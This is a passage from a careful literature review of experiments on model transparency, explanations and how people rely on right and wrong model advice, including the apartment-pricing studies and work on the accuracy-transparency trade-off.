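People who saw the coefficients followed the model's good predictions about as closely as the other groups did, but they followed its bad prediction more closely, so they were worse at telling the two apart. In Lee and See's terms, the problem was poor specificity more than general overtrust.

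### Asking for an estimate first

For Experiment 3, the researchers switched to weight of advice, which measures how far people move from a first estimate towards the model's prediction. They needed first estimates that the model had not influenced, and a small preliminary experiment had shown that these were hard to get. In it, people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment. Those with the transparent two-feature model soon began to make first estimates close to the model's predictions, apparently because they had learned its formula and were applying it themselves.

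The 1,000 people in Experiment 3 therefore estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model and went through the apartments again with their first estimates in view. A fifth group saw the black-box eight-feature display labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model".

The average weights of advice were 0.64 for both transparent models, 0.55 for the two-feature black box, 0.60 for the eight-feature black box and 0.61 for the supposed expert. The planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was not significant. The gap between the two-feature models was wider, with the transparent model's advice given more weight. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the corresponding gap in Experiment 1 went the other way, so neither gap is strong evidence.

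More surprisingly, seeing the coefficients no longer did harm. People who saw them corrected the model's predictions for both odd apartments about as well as people who did not (*p* = 0.34 for apartment 11 and 0.85 for apartment 12). Each group had about 200 people, more than in Experiment 2, where the difference was clear, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the change.

### Overload and anchoring

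Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain the difference between the experiments with two ideas. One is visual information overload. A screen full of coefficients may draw people's attention away from the apartment itself, so that they fail to notice the three bathrooms. This overload affects what people look at and is different from the strain of keeping numbers in mind. In Experiment 3, people had already studied each apartment without a model on the screen, so they had a better chance of noticing anything odd.

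The other idea is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. In Experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final estimates with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with the transparent two-feature model had guessed well, which for apartment 12 meant guessing high. Those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for such a strange layout. Their guesses were less accurate but gave them a more sensible number to anchor on. In Experiment 3, the number on the screen was each person's own first estimate, which the display couldn't have affected.

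Experiment 4 tested this account with 800 people. The researchers dropped the guessing step, so that no such anchor was on the screen, and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a warning beside each odd apartment. It pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into consideration. There were two of these apartments, the invented one from before and a new invention with one bedroom and three bathrooms in just 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

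| Apartment | Model's price | Transparent, no warning | Black box, no warning | Transparent, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected both prices significantly less. The warning eliminated the gap on the larger apartment and reduced it on the smaller one from $110,000 to $50,000, which was no longer statistically significant.

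The warning lowered estimates in both groups, but more among people with the transparent model, which fits the idea that they had overlooked the layout. The researchers present the result as support for their whole account, but it supports the idea that people overlooked the layout better than the idea that they anchored on their own guess. With the guessing step removed, seeing the coefficients still raised the estimate for the larger apartment by $110,000, compared with $120,000 for the same model in Experiment 1. If anchoring had caused much of the original gap, the gap should have shrunk more.

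Overload does not easily explain all the results either. It fits the researchers' observation that people with the transparent eight-feature model, who had the most to read, were the worst at guessing its predictions, followed it least on typical apartments and made the least accurate estimates. But those people should also have been the worst at spotting the three bathrooms, and they weren't. In both Experiments 1 and 2, people with the two-feature formula stayed closer to the inflated price, even though two coefficients are not much to take in.

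People with a black box, who had no coefficients to distract them, showed a similar pattern. Those with the two-feature model priced apartment 12 an average of $110,000 higher than those with the eight-feature model. The researchers judged that the number of features had no strong effect on error correction, and they had no hypothesis about this particular comparison. Still, the direction is odd, because the two-feature display made it plain that the model ignored the number of bedrooms, which was what made the apartment strange. One would expect people who could see this to correct the model's price more.

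The preliminary experiment suggests another possibility, that people learn the formula and begin to value apartments as it does. They would then miss the model's mistake of adding $350,000 for a third bathroom, because they would be making it too. People would learn a short formula more easily than a long one, which fits the estimates for the two transparent models. Experiment 3 would show no harm, since people had settled on their own view of each apartment before they saw the formula. A warning could easily stop people from valuing apartments as the formula does.

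This explanation is speculative. None of the experiments was designed to test it, and it explains little about the two black-box groups. But if it is correct, people using a transparent model may stop checking it independently, and a less cluttered screen would not solve that. Distinguishing between the explanations would require recording where people look or asking them to think aloud. The researchers did neither, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether people who corrected a price understood why the model had gone wrong.

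### Who found the flaw

The researchers themselves did use the coefficients to find the model's weakness. They explain that they could see that both models put an unreasonable value on additional bathrooms, and they designed the invented apartments with that in mind. This is what Shen says understanding a model is good for.

The researchers, however, were looking for a flaw, had plenty of time, and understood regression coefficients. The participants were paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50 to work through a list of apartments, and had no particular reason to look for absurd cases. These experiments therefore suggest that transparency helps someone inspecting a model more than someone using it to make a series of decisions. They don't show that transparency is useless for finding errors.

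Shen concludes that end users may not know what to do with an interpretable model, so developers should study it for them and pass on what they find, much as lawyers select and present evidence for a jury. The warning in Experiment 4 was a small example. People who knew where the model failed told participants who didn't, and this helped whether or not the participants could see the coefficients.

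The warning was also unusually accurate, because the researchers had designed the odd apartments themselves and could flag exactly those. They suggest that in practice a second model could learn to detect unusual cases. It would miss some of them and flag some ordinary cases by mistake. The first model may also be right about an unusual case, so a warning in practice might make people override good predictions.

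Their other suggestions are to ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and to hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. Experiment 3 gives some support to the first, though it also had less practice than Experiment 1 and no guessing step. Nobody in these experiments could choose whether to see the coefficients. People who ask to see them might be more likely to use them well, or they might just be curious.

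Hiding detail can also make it harder for people to understand a system. In a study of self-explaining software agents, Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that the completeness of an explanation mattered more than its soundness in giving people an accurate picture of how an agent works. Understanding how a system works is different from noticing when a particular case is unusual, and a display that helps with one may hinder the other.

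### How much weight the results can bear

The main result appeared in three of the four experiments, each with new participants, and in two of those the researchers were specifically looking for it. But they tested it with only three apartments: apartment 12 (which appeared in all four experiments), the ambiguous apartment 11, and the invented 350-square-foot apartment. All three have too many bathrooms for their size, so the experiments test only one flaw in one formula. More participants would show more precisely how people respond to that flaw, but not whether they miss other kinds of mistake.

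The odd apartments also came at or near the end, so that people would not lose trust in the model before the test was over. Tired participants might have stopped paying attention by then. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues checked this in an early version of the paper and found that people got better at guessing the model's predictions as they went along, which suggests they were not exhausted.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list several other limits of their study. The participants were laypeople, and each took part only once. An estate agent would presumably have recognised the three-bathroom apartment as odd, whether or not the coefficients were shown. The eight-feature model also had a negative coefficient for total rooms. This makes statistical sense because the model also includes bedroom and bathroom counts, but it looks like a mistake and may have put people off.

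Both models were linear. This matters less for the black-box groups, who could not tell whether the model was a simple formula or a neural network. It matters more for transparency, because nobody can display a large neural network as a short list of coefficients. The experiments tested transparency in its most favourable form, with a model that some users could work out by hand, and it still did not help them catch the error.

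The overall loss of accuracy was small. On typical apartments, the biggest difference in accuracy between any two groups with a model was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. The harm was concentrated in unusual apartments. If, hypothetically, one apartment in 50 were like apartment 12, a loss of about $125,000 on it would average out at $2,500 per apartment. Whether that is tolerable depends on the job, since in a hospital, treating other patients correctly would hardly make up for a missed diagnosis.

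There are still good reasons to prefer a transparent model. A court may need to know that a model does not use race, and developers can repair what they can inspect. The researchers add that people may be more willing to adopt simple models. Since every group with a model did much better than the group without one, a display that persuaded more people to use a model could improve decisions overall, even if it made occasional errors harder to see. The experiments did not test this, because participants could not choose whether they got a model.

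### Shen's claim about levels of automation

Shen cites this paper for the claim that people assign higher levels of automation to transparent models, even when those models are less accurate. The paper does not support that claim, because the participants never chose a level of automation and gave the final estimate for every apartment themselves.

The transparent models, which showed their coefficients, were as accurate as the same models with the coefficients hidden. The two-feature and eight-feature models also had nearly identical accuracy.

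Shen cites the 2021 version, but earlier versions do not support the claim either. The first, from February 2018, describes three experiments, and a later draft adds the fourth. In both, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues held the predictions equal and did not measure any level of automation. The early versions used the word "trust" for what the published paper more cautiously describes as following the model's predictions, which may have encouraged a looser reading. But they report that trust in this sense did not differ between the transparent two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model.

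Shen next writes that people were less able to correct the mistakes of interpretable models. This fairly summarizes Experiments 1, 2 and 4 but omits the null result in Experiment 3. Shen also suggests that an understandable model lulls people into a false sense of comfort, but that is Shen's interpretation. The researchers blame overload and anchoring, and the small rise in confidence that might have supported Shen's view did not recur in the second experiment.

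The claim about automation levels could still be true. People might well hand more of a job to a model they can understand, even if it is less accurate, but an experiment that kept accuracy constant can't test this. Studies that vary both accuracy and transparency come closer to testing it.

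## Studies that set transparency against accuracy

The studies that vary accuracy as well as transparency, or have people weigh one against the other, measure different things: what people say they value, which model they choose, and how they treat its advice once they have it. It helps to keep these separate, because the same person might praise transparency in a survey, choose the more accurate black box when offered both, and then ignore its advice. Shen's claim about levels of automation concerns another matter, how much of the job people hand over.

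### What people say they value

For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. They told participants that an AI is "explainable" if people can know and understand, in non-technical terms, how it arrives at a decision. A transparent model would fit that description, and perhaps a black box with a good explanation would too.

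In the first study, 170 people rated how important it was for a model to be explainable "even if it performs accurately" in 20 real applications. The median rating was 4 out of 5, ranging from 2 for organising pictures to 5 for reviewing parole. In a later study, 261 people gave separate ratings for models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The average rating fell only slightly as accuracy rose and never dropped below 3.72. These people apparently cared about explainability however accurate the model was, but they did not have to give anything up for it.

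In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five applications, including allocating vaccines, hiring staff and giving standby passengers a seat. Zero meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people in the first of these studies and −0.32 among 1,344 in the second.

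Those averages don't show how much accuracy people would give up, because the positions on the slider did not stand for particular percentages. The preference for accuracy was also mild, considering that the explainable end of the slider offered a hiring program that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless however explainable it was. The reported test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 in both studies, around four times the average preference, so many answers probably fell on the explainability side. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more valuable.

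High stakes had what looks like a contradictory effect. In a study of 84 people, participants rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. In the slider studies, those same conditions moved people further towards accuracy. The shift for high stakes was 0.42 in the first slider study and 0.28 in the second, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. (The researchers call the effects in the second study extremely small.)

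It seems too harsh to call these attitudes "capricious", as Nussberger and colleagues do. A patient waiting for a serious diagnosis cares more than someone choosing a film about both getting a correct answer and knowing the reasons for it, but may still care most about the correct answer. A high rating for the importance of an explanation is therefore poor evidence of how much accuracy a person would give up to get one.

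### Which system people choose

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, put actual percentages on the trade-off. They asked 468 people, recruited online, to imagine selecting an AI system for an organisation. Each person read about one use: diagnosing the risk of an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Three systems were available:

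| System | Accuracy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full |
| B | 85% | Partial |
| C | 95% | None |

The published mean and standard deviation imply that about a third of the participants chose each system. Roughly two thirds therefore gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy for some transparency, and half of those accepted 25 errors in every 100 cases, instead of 5, for full transparency. This is decent evidence that many people will choose a transparent model that they know is less accurate. It doesn't show a general preference for transparency, because about as many people chose the black box as chose the fully transparent system.

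The choices depended on the use, so they were not entirely random, although random choices would also produce an even split. According to the published regression, about 24% of people in the medical scenario chose the fully transparent system and 43% the most accurate one. For hiring and lending, about 37% chose the fully transparent system and 29% the most accurate one. All four uses are serious, so high stakes alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that people don't expect to understand medical reasoning even when they are shown it. The factors that the experiment varied explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

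Participants who gave up accuracy for transparency tended to trust the system they chose less (the correlation between its accuracy and their trust in it was 0.27). They were also less inclined to trust automated systems in general. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that such people want transparency because it lets them monitor and control the system. If so, some of them might well hand over less of the job to it. However, participants answered the questions about trust after choosing a system, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

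Describing a system as 95% accurate, rather than as wrong 5% of the time, did not significantly change which system people picked, but it did make them trust their chosen system slightly more and think it more competent.

The exercise took about seven minutes, and nobody used a system or suffered from its mistakes. Participants only read a product description that promised "full transparency", so they could not find out whether they would understand what the system showed them. A hospital manager buying a real system would have more time, more information and more to lose.

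### Whether the trade-off is real

Choosing the 75% system makes sense only if its transparency helps people understand it and no transparent system is as accurate as the opaque one. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) examined both assumptions in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained models to predict which students would fail, using 1,044 records of Portuguese school students, and which houses would sell for at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales in King County, Washington.

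The best black-box model was right 89% of the time on each data set, and the best transparent model 88%. The difference was larger for houses on a measure designed for limited budgets, such as when tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses and want as many of those as possible to be expensive. On that measure, the best black box scored 85% and the best transparent model 78%. On the equivalent measure for students, both scored 77%. A gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy looks unrealistic for tabular data like these. Bell and colleagues did not test models that work with images, such as those for diagnosing eye disease.

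They then tested how well people understood three of the models: a linear formula, a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions) and a black box called a random forest. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each used one transparent model and one black box. Everyone saw which features mattered most to each model overall. They also saw the transparent model's formula or tree, and some saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to a prediction by the black box.

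People had to work out what the model would predict for a student or house, and which feature was the most important. The transparent models as a group did not do significantly better or worse than the black boxes on either task. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who saw eight coefficients were no better at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw none. People also found the transparent models more confusing than the black boxes. With the decision tree, they often picked the feature at the top of the diagram as the most important, whether or not it was.

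The study found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real one of several percentage points. Each person did each task only once per model, which gave 160 answers for each type of model in each field. Some people also misunderstood the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the particular case they were shown.

Bell and colleagues argue that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. Their survey gives this only limited support, because the participants never used the most accurate black box. The random forest they used was no more accurate than the linear formula on the school data (87% each) and only slightly more accurate on the housing data (89% against 87%). Bell and colleagues also did not ask participants which model they trusted or would choose. The survey does suggest that a buyer who gives up accuracy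 for transparency may not gain much understanding.

### How people treat the advice

People respond to accuracy when they know about it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured how much laypeople said they trusted a model and how often they changed their own predictions to match it. Trust depended on both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), people estimated prison terms in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a model. Those with the more accurate model trusted it more and relied on it more.

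A transparent but inaccurate model therefore starts at a disadvantage with anyone who can see its record. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether explanations could make up for this disadvantage. Participants imagined managing social media for a company that sells to teenagers and young adults. They labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled a second set while seeing a classifier's labels. The experimenters described the second set as "very similar", but it contained the same tweets.

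Each person was assigned one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers made the third by training the first on reversed labels. Some people saw only the classifier's label for each tweet. Others also saw four highlighted words in the tweet, either the ones that had most influenced the classifier or four picked at random. To check that the influential words were faithful explanations, the researchers gave the classifiers only those four words, and they repeated their original label at least 97% of the time. With random words, they did so 72% to 77% of the time.

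The researchers measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire and by watching how often people abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. They call this second measure "observed trust", but it is overreliance in the narrow sense used for studies where people answer twice. The results for the 286 valid participants were:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Switches from right to wrong, per opportunity |
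|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

In the questionnaire, participants always reported more trust in a more accurate classifier than in a less accurate one, whatever the explanation. For example, the 76% accurate classifier with faithful highlighting scored 2.6, while the 97% accurate classifier with no explanation scored 3.0. None of the explanations raised reported trust at any level of accuracy.

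Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than explanations, but this depends heavily on the range of accuracy they tested. The range included a classifier that was wrong 97% of the time, which nobody would deploy. Without it, the two factors look about equally important. Among people who saw no highlighting, reducing accuracy from 97% to 76% lowered trust by 0.4 points. Among people with the 76% classifier, replacing faithful highlighting with random highlighting also lowered trust by 0.4 points.

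The researchers also conclude that a faithful explanation can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This is true of the bad classifier they tested, but people can judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, and they would have disagreed with nearly every label it gave. The conclusion may not hold for a patient who can't check a diagnosis.

The results for the 97% classifier are only weak evidence that an explanation can persuade people without informing them. Those who saw faithful highlighting said they trusted the classifier less than those who saw none, yet they switched to its wrong labels six times as often (36% against 6%). They were only slightly more likely to accept its help when they themselves were wrong (32% against 26%). But a 97% accurate classifier makes only about one mistake in a set of 15 tweets, and each group had around 32 people, so the gap in switching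 to wrong labels comes down to about ten people changing their minds about one tweet each. With the 76% classifier, which made three or four mistakes per set, faithful highlighting made almost no difference (12% against 11%). The researchers describe their behavioural results as ambiguous.

A more recent experiment gives better evidence about wrong advice. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

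When a score was too low, the bars in the chart were too low as well. In one case the chart showed the applicant's final grade as a serious weakness, although the CV showed it was above average. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, even though the researchers had expected contradictions like this to help people spot the mistake. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference.

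People still trusted the accurate scores more and moved further from the inaccurate ones, but they were not very good at telling them apart. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of the good scores at 2.72 and of the bad ones at 2.51. The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, which may be why they accepted its mistakes more readily. The experiment tested only one kind of error, always in the same direction, and six graduate students had judged the "true" suitability of each applicant. Even so, the result resembles the one for the three-bathroom apartment, where the reason for the error was also on the screen and people corrected it less.

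### How much people would hand over

None of these studies measured how much automation people would choose, so they do not test Shen's claim about levels of automation. The people labelling tweets and rating applicants made the final decision in every case, and the people who picked a system for a hospital or a bank did not say whether it should advise the staff or replace them. The studies measured what people say they value, which system they pick in an imaginary purchase, and how they treat advice.

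Nussberger and colleagues came closest in their first study. Half the participants read about systems that made recommendations to a human, and the other half read about systems that decided on the human's behalf. If people wanted transparency mainly as a condition for letting a machine take over, they should have rated it more important for the systems that decided, but the ratings did not differ significantly. However, the researchers set the level of automation themselves, so the ratings don't show what level people would have picked.

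They also cite an experiment with a program that recommended jokes. People who found the program opaque avoided relying on it, even though they knew it did better than humans. This suggests that opacity can put people off a better machine, but the alternative in this experiment was human judgement, not a worse but transparent machine.

A direct test would have people choose a level of automation on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for transparent and black-box models of differing accuracy, then bear the consequences, ideally with money at stake. It is hard to predict from existing studies whether people would give more control to a transparent model or to a more accurate black box. People trust accurate models more, which favours the black box. Many choose transparency anyway, but some of them may do so to keep control themselves.

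## Experiments that attach explanations to right and wrong advice

In most experiments on explanations, participants work through a series of cases with a model's advice, and the researchers record when they take it. Participants do not choose the model or decide how much of the job to hand over. Usually they all see the same cases and advice, and the researchers randomly assign some of them to see explanations too. The researchers pick the cases so that a known share of the advice is wrong, which lets them count overreliance and underreliance separately.

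The explanations are usually of three types:

- *Highlighted features* mark the parts of the input that counted most towards the answer, such as words in a review or patches of a photograph. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, can estimate these from a model's inputs and outputs.
- *Similar examples* are cases from the model's training data that resemble the one in question.
- *Rules* state conditions that are enough to produce the answer, whatever the other facts of the case.

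All of them explain one answer at a time, whereas the coefficients in the apartment experiments described the whole model.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they compared, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87.0%. When the AI is that much better than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow its advice will improve their decisions, and so can look informative.

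To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. The third task had 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model, which the researchers trained further for each task. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In preliminary tests, people working alone had scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on logic.

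For the reviews, the researchers compared six conditions, with about 100 people in each:

- no AI
- the AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage
- the same, with highlights on the words that most supported the answer
- the same, with highlights for both the answer and the alternative
- an "adaptive" version, which highlighted words for the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low
- the adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand

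Because highlights are little use for showing a logical contradiction, the explanations for the LSAT questions were short written arguments. No automatic method at the time could produce reasonable arguments, so the researchers condensed the book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers.

After every answer, participants learned whether they were right. On the review tasks they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI got 84% right, so copying it would not earn the bonus.

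Seeing the AI's answer and confidence improved people's accuracy on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with this help, which beat both the people and the AI working separately. Scores rose by a relative 2.2% for books and 20.1% for logic. Adding explanations, including those written or picked by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. On beer, for example, people who also saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88% (*p* = 0.24 for the difference from 89%).

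That average combines two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness". They chart this split with confidence intervals but report no significance test for it, so it is less certain than the finding that overall accuracy did not improve.

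The average was bound to be insensitive to overreliance. If *r* is a person's accuracy when the AI is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong, then on the reviews

$$\text{team accuracy} = 0.84\,r + 0.16\,w$$

so a gain of one percentage point in *r* cancels a loss of more than five points in *w*. On the logic questions, where the AI was wrong more often, it cancels a loss of about two. An explanation could therefore make people noticeably worse at catching errors without changing their overall score.

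The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw its answer explained did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. The researchers suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, whatever the explanation. Participants' comments fit this account. In a sample that the researchers coded, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for logic.

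The participants who got no explanations still saw the AI's confidence, which was a useful cue. The researchers split each set of reviews at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the more confident half and 18 of the 25 in the other half, so seven of its eight mistakes came with a lower confidence score. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations add anything to a good confidence score, which is harder than improving on advice alone. Many real systems show no such score, or an unreliable one. RoBERTa's scores were poorly calibrated until the researchers corrected them.

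Participants liked the explanations more than the results warranted. In the beer-review task, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The researchers also coded comments on the explanations from about 330 people. Of these, 29 said they used the explanations to read faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, which is the main use designers hope for. Others may have checked without mentioning it.

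In the 2026 experiment with job applicants, explanations kept people closer to bad scores but made little difference when the scores were good. This reproduced only the harmful half of the pattern from the beer and logic tasks.

### Photographs of similar birds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanations that highlighted features with explanations that showed similar examples. They asked 274 people, about half of them psychology students, to identify the birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants answered, saw an image classifier's suggestion, and answered again. The classifier was right on seven of the 12 photographs (58%), and the researchers told participants it was about as accurate as an average person.

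Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw one of three explanations: the photograph with SHAP highlighting, the two training photographs that the classifier's network represented most similarly to it, or those two photographs with highlighting.

| Explanation | First answers right | Final answers right | Corrected a wrong answer when the advice was right | Abandoned a right answer when the advice was wrong |
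|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 11.2% |
| Highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 16.3% |
| Similar examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 20.7% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 27.3% |

People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, abandoned right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. People who saw examples also accepted more right advice than people who saw only highlighting. Examples seem to have made people more willing to take the classifier's advice, right or wrong, as explanations did in the beer and logic tasks. Casolin and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and chose their comparisons after collecting the data.

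A second part of the experiment tested how well the explanations helped people understand the classifier. Participants saw four new photographs and guessed what the classifier would suggest, using only the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong and both examples showed the suggested species, people with examples guessed it 33.6 points more often than people with highlighting. By this measure, examples made the classifier's mistakes more interpretable. Yet people with examples were the most easily misled in the first part of the experiment, although one would expect more interpretable mistakes to be easier to reject.

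The two results are compatible, given what participants saw. In an invented example, the classifier labels a crow as a raven and displays two photographs of ravens that look a lot like the crow. The photographs make it easy to work out that the classifier's answer is "raven", but they also make that answer look correct, because they show real ravens that do resemble the bird. The researchers doubt whether their guessing test measures understanding, since people could identify the classifier's answer without knowing the reason for it.

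Earlier comparisons of highlighting and examples conflict. Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which highlighting helped people tell right advice from wrong but examples did not. They also cite one by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice. The results with bird photographs are therefore not enough to conclude that examples are generally more dangerous than highlighting.

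### Explanations that changed little or put people off

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found no sign that explanations raised reliance on the AI. They recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk. Half predicted from census records whether a person had a high income, and half predicted from court data whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some also saw a rule explaining it, such as (to invent an example) "if the defendant is under 25 and has more than three previous offences, predict reoffending". Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

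A neural network predicted income with an average accuracy of 84%, and a simpler kind of classifier predicted reoffending with an average accuracy of 69%. Seeing the AI's predictions made people significantly more accurate on income but not on reoffending. Adding the rules did not significantly change their accuracy on either task. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes, but the rules did not significantly change this ability. The rules also did not make people more confident.

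With 50 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. The rules may also have had little chance to work. Participants did not take significantly longer over each case when given rules, which suggests that many skimmed or ignored them. Constant feedback would also have shown participants how accurate the AI was, whether or not they read the rules.

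The experiment also shows why the group with unexplained predictions is essential. On the income task, people with predictions and rules were clearly more accurate than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that anyone comparing only those two groups would have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions.

*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that some explanations made people trust an AI less. Participants searched a queue of news stories, half of them fake, for 12 true ones to share. An AI assistant that combined four neural and tree-based classifiers labelled each story true or fake, and the researchers arranged the queue so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the assistant's predictions. A second also saw a heatmap of the keywords behind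 each prediction, a third saw the predictions and how much weight each related article and its source had carried, and a fourth saw all of this.

At the end, participants estimated how accurate the assistant had been:

| Explanation | Average estimate (true figure 75%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Keyword heatmap | 46% |
| Articles and sources | 59% |
| All of these | 50% |

Only the difference between the heatmap and the articles was statistically significant, so it is not clear that either explanation changed people's estimates compared with no explanation. The behavioural result looks stronger. The agreement rate in the heatmap group was 51%, significantly lower than in each of the other groups, where it was about 70%. But the researchers counted agreement only when a participant had clicked to reveal the prediction, so the low rate could partly reflect people who stopped looking at the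 predictions.

Mohseni and colleagues believe that the heatmap helped people avoid overtrust by revealing that the assistant relied on keywords. The written comments support the claim that it revealed this reliance. When describing how the assistant reasoned, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation. The claim that the heatmap reduced overtrust is harder to justify, because every group on average underestimated the assistant's accuracy, and the heatmap group underestimated it most. The explanations also did not significantly increase the share of true stories among those people passed on.

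Differences between participants may explain some of the disagreement among studies. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in a geography-guessing task, the effect of each kind of explanation on joint performance depended on user traits such as openness and experience. If this is common, a group average could show no effect even though explanations helped some people and harmed others.

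### Explanations with nothing in them

Dijkstra's work on expert systems suggested that people may take a machine's explanation as a sign of competence without studying what it says. If so, an empty explanation should raise trust about as much as a real one. If people do read explanations, their trust should depend on the content.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) borrowed their method from an experiment in which a researcher asked to use a library photocopier ahead of other people. When the job was small, 60% agreed to a plain request, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first, 93% agreed.

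The new version used a mock-up of a phone app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in computing, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

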